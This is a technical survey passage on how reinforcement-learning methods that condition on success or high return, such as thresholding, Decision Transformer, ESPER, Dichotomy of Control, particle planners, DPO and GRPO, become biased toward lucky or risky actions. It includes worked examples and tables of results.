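Many tasks have graded rewards, so the designer has to decide what counts as success. Russo keeps the original objective by rescaling the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, then labeling each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled reward. The average success rate then equals the average rescaled reward, so the guarantee applies to expected reward.

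Designers more often set a threshold and keep every trajectory above it. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses equally often between the coin toss for 1 or −1 and an equally long route to a sure 0.5, for an expected reward of 0.25. The choice of rule determines what the agent learns:

| Rule for success | Toss succeeds | Sure 0.5 succeeds | Odds of choosing the toss | New expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
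| Rescaled reward | 50% | 75% | 0.67 to 1 | 0.30 |
| Reward above 0.4 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 to 1 | 0.33 |
| Reward above 0.9 | 50% | 0% | Always the toss | 0 |
| Exponentiated reward, $\lambda=0.25$ | 50% | 14% | 3.7 to 1 | 0.11 |

The threshold of 0.4 works better than the faithful rule because it separates the options more sharply, while a threshold of 0.9 selects only for luck. Russo quantifies this trade-off as the ratio of the immediate gain in true reward under a substitute rule to the gain under the faithful rule. To calculate this ratio, divide the substitute rule's action influence by the faithful rule's, take the square root, and multiply by the correlation between the advantages that the two rules assign to actions. High influence in the substitute rule therefore amplifies the gain if the correlation is positive and the loss if it is negative.

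Russo also considers 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine have a mean of 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1, and one reliably gives around 0.9. With a success threshold of 0.8, the reliable arm succeeds 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical volatile arm. With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable arm succeeds 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 6%, so imitating successful outcomes moves the policy away from the best arm.

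### Asking for a high return

A return-conditioned policy doesn't need a threshold fixed in advance. It learns to predict the action from the current state and the return, which is the total reward that followed. The designer asks for a return $R^*$, and after each step the agent subtracts the reward it just received from that target. The best-known example, Decision Transformer, makes these predictions with the kind of neural network used in language models. Rawat reports that a small, simpler network performs about as well on most of a standard set of locomotion tasks, so the conditioning seems to matter more than the architecture.

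With perfect training, the policy is

$$\pi(a|s,R^*)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|s)\,\Pr(\text{return}=R^*\,|\,s,a)$$

Suppose an agent can choose between the toss and a sure reward of 0.5. If the designer asks for 1, the agent always chooses the toss and earns 0 on average. If the designer asks for 0.5, the agent takes the sure reward and earns 0.5. Rawat describes the policy as favoring a high upper tail over a high expectation.

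The standard example comes from Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*. An agent has three actions, which the recorded data contain in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is also a losing gamble. Among recordings with a return of 1, two thirds use the safe action and one third the gamble that can also pay 1. A policy that copies them earns

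$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

More data cannot help, because the frequencies are already exact.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way can reliably achieve a goal only if the goal is independent of luck. Once we know the history and the agent's action, learning that the trajectory reached the goal must tell us nothing more about the next state. In other words, conditioning on the goal must leave the transitions untilted. Their method, ESPER, looks for suitable goals in three steps:

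1. A neural network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. It tries to make the cluster informative about the agent's actions but useless to a second network that predicts the next state.
2. The method calculates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average return, in place of the return that the trajectory happened to earn.

In the gambling example, each action can form its own cluster, so a request for an average of 1 selects the safe action. Paster and colleagues also tested Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to block the rightmost column, and a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the expected value of each action. The best possible score on each task was 1:

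| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Luck may not explain all of these differences. The reward in 2048 is 1 for reaching the target tile and 0 otherwise, so asking for a return of 1 means imitating successful games. In theory, this weights each move by its true chance of success. The recordings mixed a trained player with a random one, and Decision Transformer may have improved too little on that mixture.

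### Keeping luck out of the goal

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the return with a learned summary $z$ of the future. The summary may reveal what the agent will do, but must contain no information about how chance events will turn out. If $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current state, the requirement is

$$I(r_t;z\,|\,h_t,a_t)=0,\qquad I(s_{t+1};z\,|\,h_t,a_t)=0$$

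where $I$ is mutual information. To act, the agent samples many summaries, estimates the average return that followed each one, and uses the best. An ordinary KL penalty on the summary would not be enough, because it limits information about the agent's actions as much as information about luck.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, one action leads to a reward of 100 with probability 0.01, and another gives 10 for certain. An agent asked for the highest recorded return picks the first action, which earns only 1 on average. A summary that excludes luck cannot distinguish the rare runs that received 100 from the other runs that took the same action, so its estimated value is 1 and the agent chooses the certain 10. They prove that the estimated value of each summary matches what the agent actually earns, provided that training is perfect and the data reflect the true environment.

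They also found a counterexample to ESPER's original theory, which assumed that the current state and action were enough to rule out hidden luck. Paster and colleagues corrected their theorem to condition on the whole history, but they report that ESPER works well in practice without that conditioning.

In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, imitating successful outcomes leads to excessive caution more than gambling. A good arm pays 1 with probability $1-p$ and a bad arm with probability $p$, but the recorded policy pulls the good arm only a fraction $p$ of the time. At $p=0.1$ it wins 18% of the time. Both arms contribute equally to the recorded wins, so a policy that imitates them chooses at random and wins 50% of the time, nearly three times the original rate but well below the 90% available from the good arm. The dichotomy-of-control method came close to the best result at every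 $p$ tested.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on a frozen-lake task where moves could slip sideways. When 30% of the recorded actions were random, it performed about as well as Decision Transformer. At 70%, it still learned a reasonable policy, while Decision Transformer hardly improved on imitating all the recorded behavior. Unlike methods that estimate expected values, however, Yang and colleagues' method cannot combine good parts of different trajectories.

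### Planners that resample lucky trajectories

Some planners select trajectories in simulation, before the agent acts. Piche, Thomas and colleagues introduced one for continuous problems in *Probabilistic Planning with Sequential Monte Carlo methods*. It simulates many trajectories, called particles, and weights those with higher rewards more heavily. From time to time it resamples, duplicating heavy particles and dropping light ones. The agent then chooses among the first actions of the remaining particles. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) uses the same approach to plan while the agent is running.

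A planner can be optimistic even when its simulator is perfectly accurate. Suppose it simulates 256,000 particles with the default policy on the two routes. About 1,000 complete the safe route and 16,000 complete the risky one, where 8,000 win the toss and 8,000 lose. At $\lambda=0.25$, a losing particle has about 1/3,000 of a winner's weight, so the 8,000 losers together weigh about as much as three winners. The risky route therefore gets about eight times the total weight of the safe route, almost all of it from particles that won the toss.

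More elaborate weights can correct the forecast without correcting the choice. de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement*, draw actions from a proposal distribution $g$ and update the weight of a particle by

$$w_t=w_{t-1}\,\frac{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}{g(a_t|s_t)}\,e^{R(s_t,a_t)/\lambda}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z(s_{t+1})]}{z(s_t)}$$

where $z$ is desirability. The weight includes the average desirability of all the states that could come next. One step later, it is divided by the desirability of the state that did come next, which cancels the effect of a lucky toss. If the planner knew $z$ exactly, half of the surviving particles on the risky route would therefore be losers. But the average of $z$ is still the exponential average, so the planner still favours that route by 8 to 1.

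de Vries and colleagues state that conditioning improves on the expected reward of the original policy. Their derivation assumes that, once we know the state and action, the next state is independent of later success. This is false for a gamble. In the choice between the toss and a sure 0.5, exact conditioning reduces the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.11.

*VariBASed*, a later paper by de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), addresses the problem directly for an agent that is uncertain about its environment and updates its beliefs as it learns. Naively conditioning on success distorts the agent's model of transitions, rewards and beliefs, so the agent would also expect to discover that its environment is favourable. The paper's remedy, like Levine's, is to tilt only the policy. The planner learned faster with a larger simulation budget, but the experiments did not measure optimism separately.

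Tolpin also uses particles, but weights whole policies by their expected reward. A planner usually has to estimate that reward from a single simulated run, and exponentiating a noisy estimate can again favor policies that got lucky. Tolpin therefore makes all the particles in a round share the same random events, so that differences in weight reflect differences between policies.

In a simple calculation, sharing alone removes only part of the bias. At $\lambda=0.25$, with many particles and independent tosses, the toss gets 79% of the weight against a sure 0.5. If every particle shares one toss, its weight averages 44% over many rounds, compared with 12% when the planner exponentiates the true expected reward. The calculation does not include the training of the distribution from which Tolpin's full method draws policies.

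Diffusion planners can have the same bias. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes how they learn to generate plausible trajectories and use a reward model to guide generation towards good ones. Their target is again the distribution of trajectories given success. If a trajectory includes future states as well as actions, the guidance favours lucky states in addition to good actions.

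### Why single replies from language models are different

Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn a high score while penalising its KL divergence from the original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that common methods for training models on human preferences can be read as conditioning on preferred outcomes. For a single reply, this causes no transition bias. Each action adds a token, a word or part of a word, and the next state is just the old text with that token at the end. The model can therefore produce the KL-control solution exactly, because it chooses every token. Russo points out that imitation of successful replies also avoids a mismatch between the text in training and the text the model later produces. (A random score would still be a gamble, even though the text is not.)

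An agent that uses tools receives text that it did not choose, such as search results or error messages. Suppose a training method weights complete runs by their exponentiated reward. Given the history $h$, its target policy is

$$\pi^*(a|h)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|h)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\lambda}\,\big|\,h,a\big]$$

The method averages over the tools' random responses, so it overvalues actions with variable results, just as exact KL control does. Leaving the tools' text out of the training loss does not prevent this, because the agent's actions still come from lucky runs. However, if each run either passes or fails, keeping only the passing runs weights each action by its true pass rate.

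Other training methods treat noise differently. In *Follow the Winners*, de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) calculate the certainty equivalent of a noisy return under several of these methods. For a Gaussian return with variance $\sigma^2$, exponential weighting at $\lambda=1$ adds $\sigma^2/2$ to the mean. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each run with the average of several runs on the same prompt, adds nothing, so it is risk-neutral.

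Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs in which one response is better. Its bias is bounded, because a very lucky run can win a comparison but earns no extra credit for winning by a wide margin. If returns in the data have mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, noise changes the value of an action with mean $\mu$ by

$$(\mu-\mu_0)\Big(\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}}-1\Big)$$

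This overvalues actions below the average and undervalues actions above it. With $\mu_0=0$, $\sigma_0^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=3$, an action with a mean of −1 is valued at −0.5, and one with a mean of 1 is valued at 0.5. *Follow the Winners* itself trains on the best few runs from small random batches and has a similar bias, but towards a selection threshold that rises as selection gets stricter.

de Vries and colleagues tested these predictions on a bandit problem whose best arm had a mean of 10, while another arm had a mean of 0 and much more noise. As the noise grew, a version with exponential weights was the first to fall for the noisy arm. DPO and their own method held out longer but eventually chose at random, while GRPO stayed with the best arm if its learning rate fell as the noise rose.

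Their tests on language-model agents provide less evidence about gambling. The agents solved box-pushing puzzles and answered questions with a search tool, and the new method performed about as well as GRPO. Apart from a small penalty for formatting errors, both tasks reward only final success, so they do not test whether an agent would give up a good, reliable result for a small chance of a better one.
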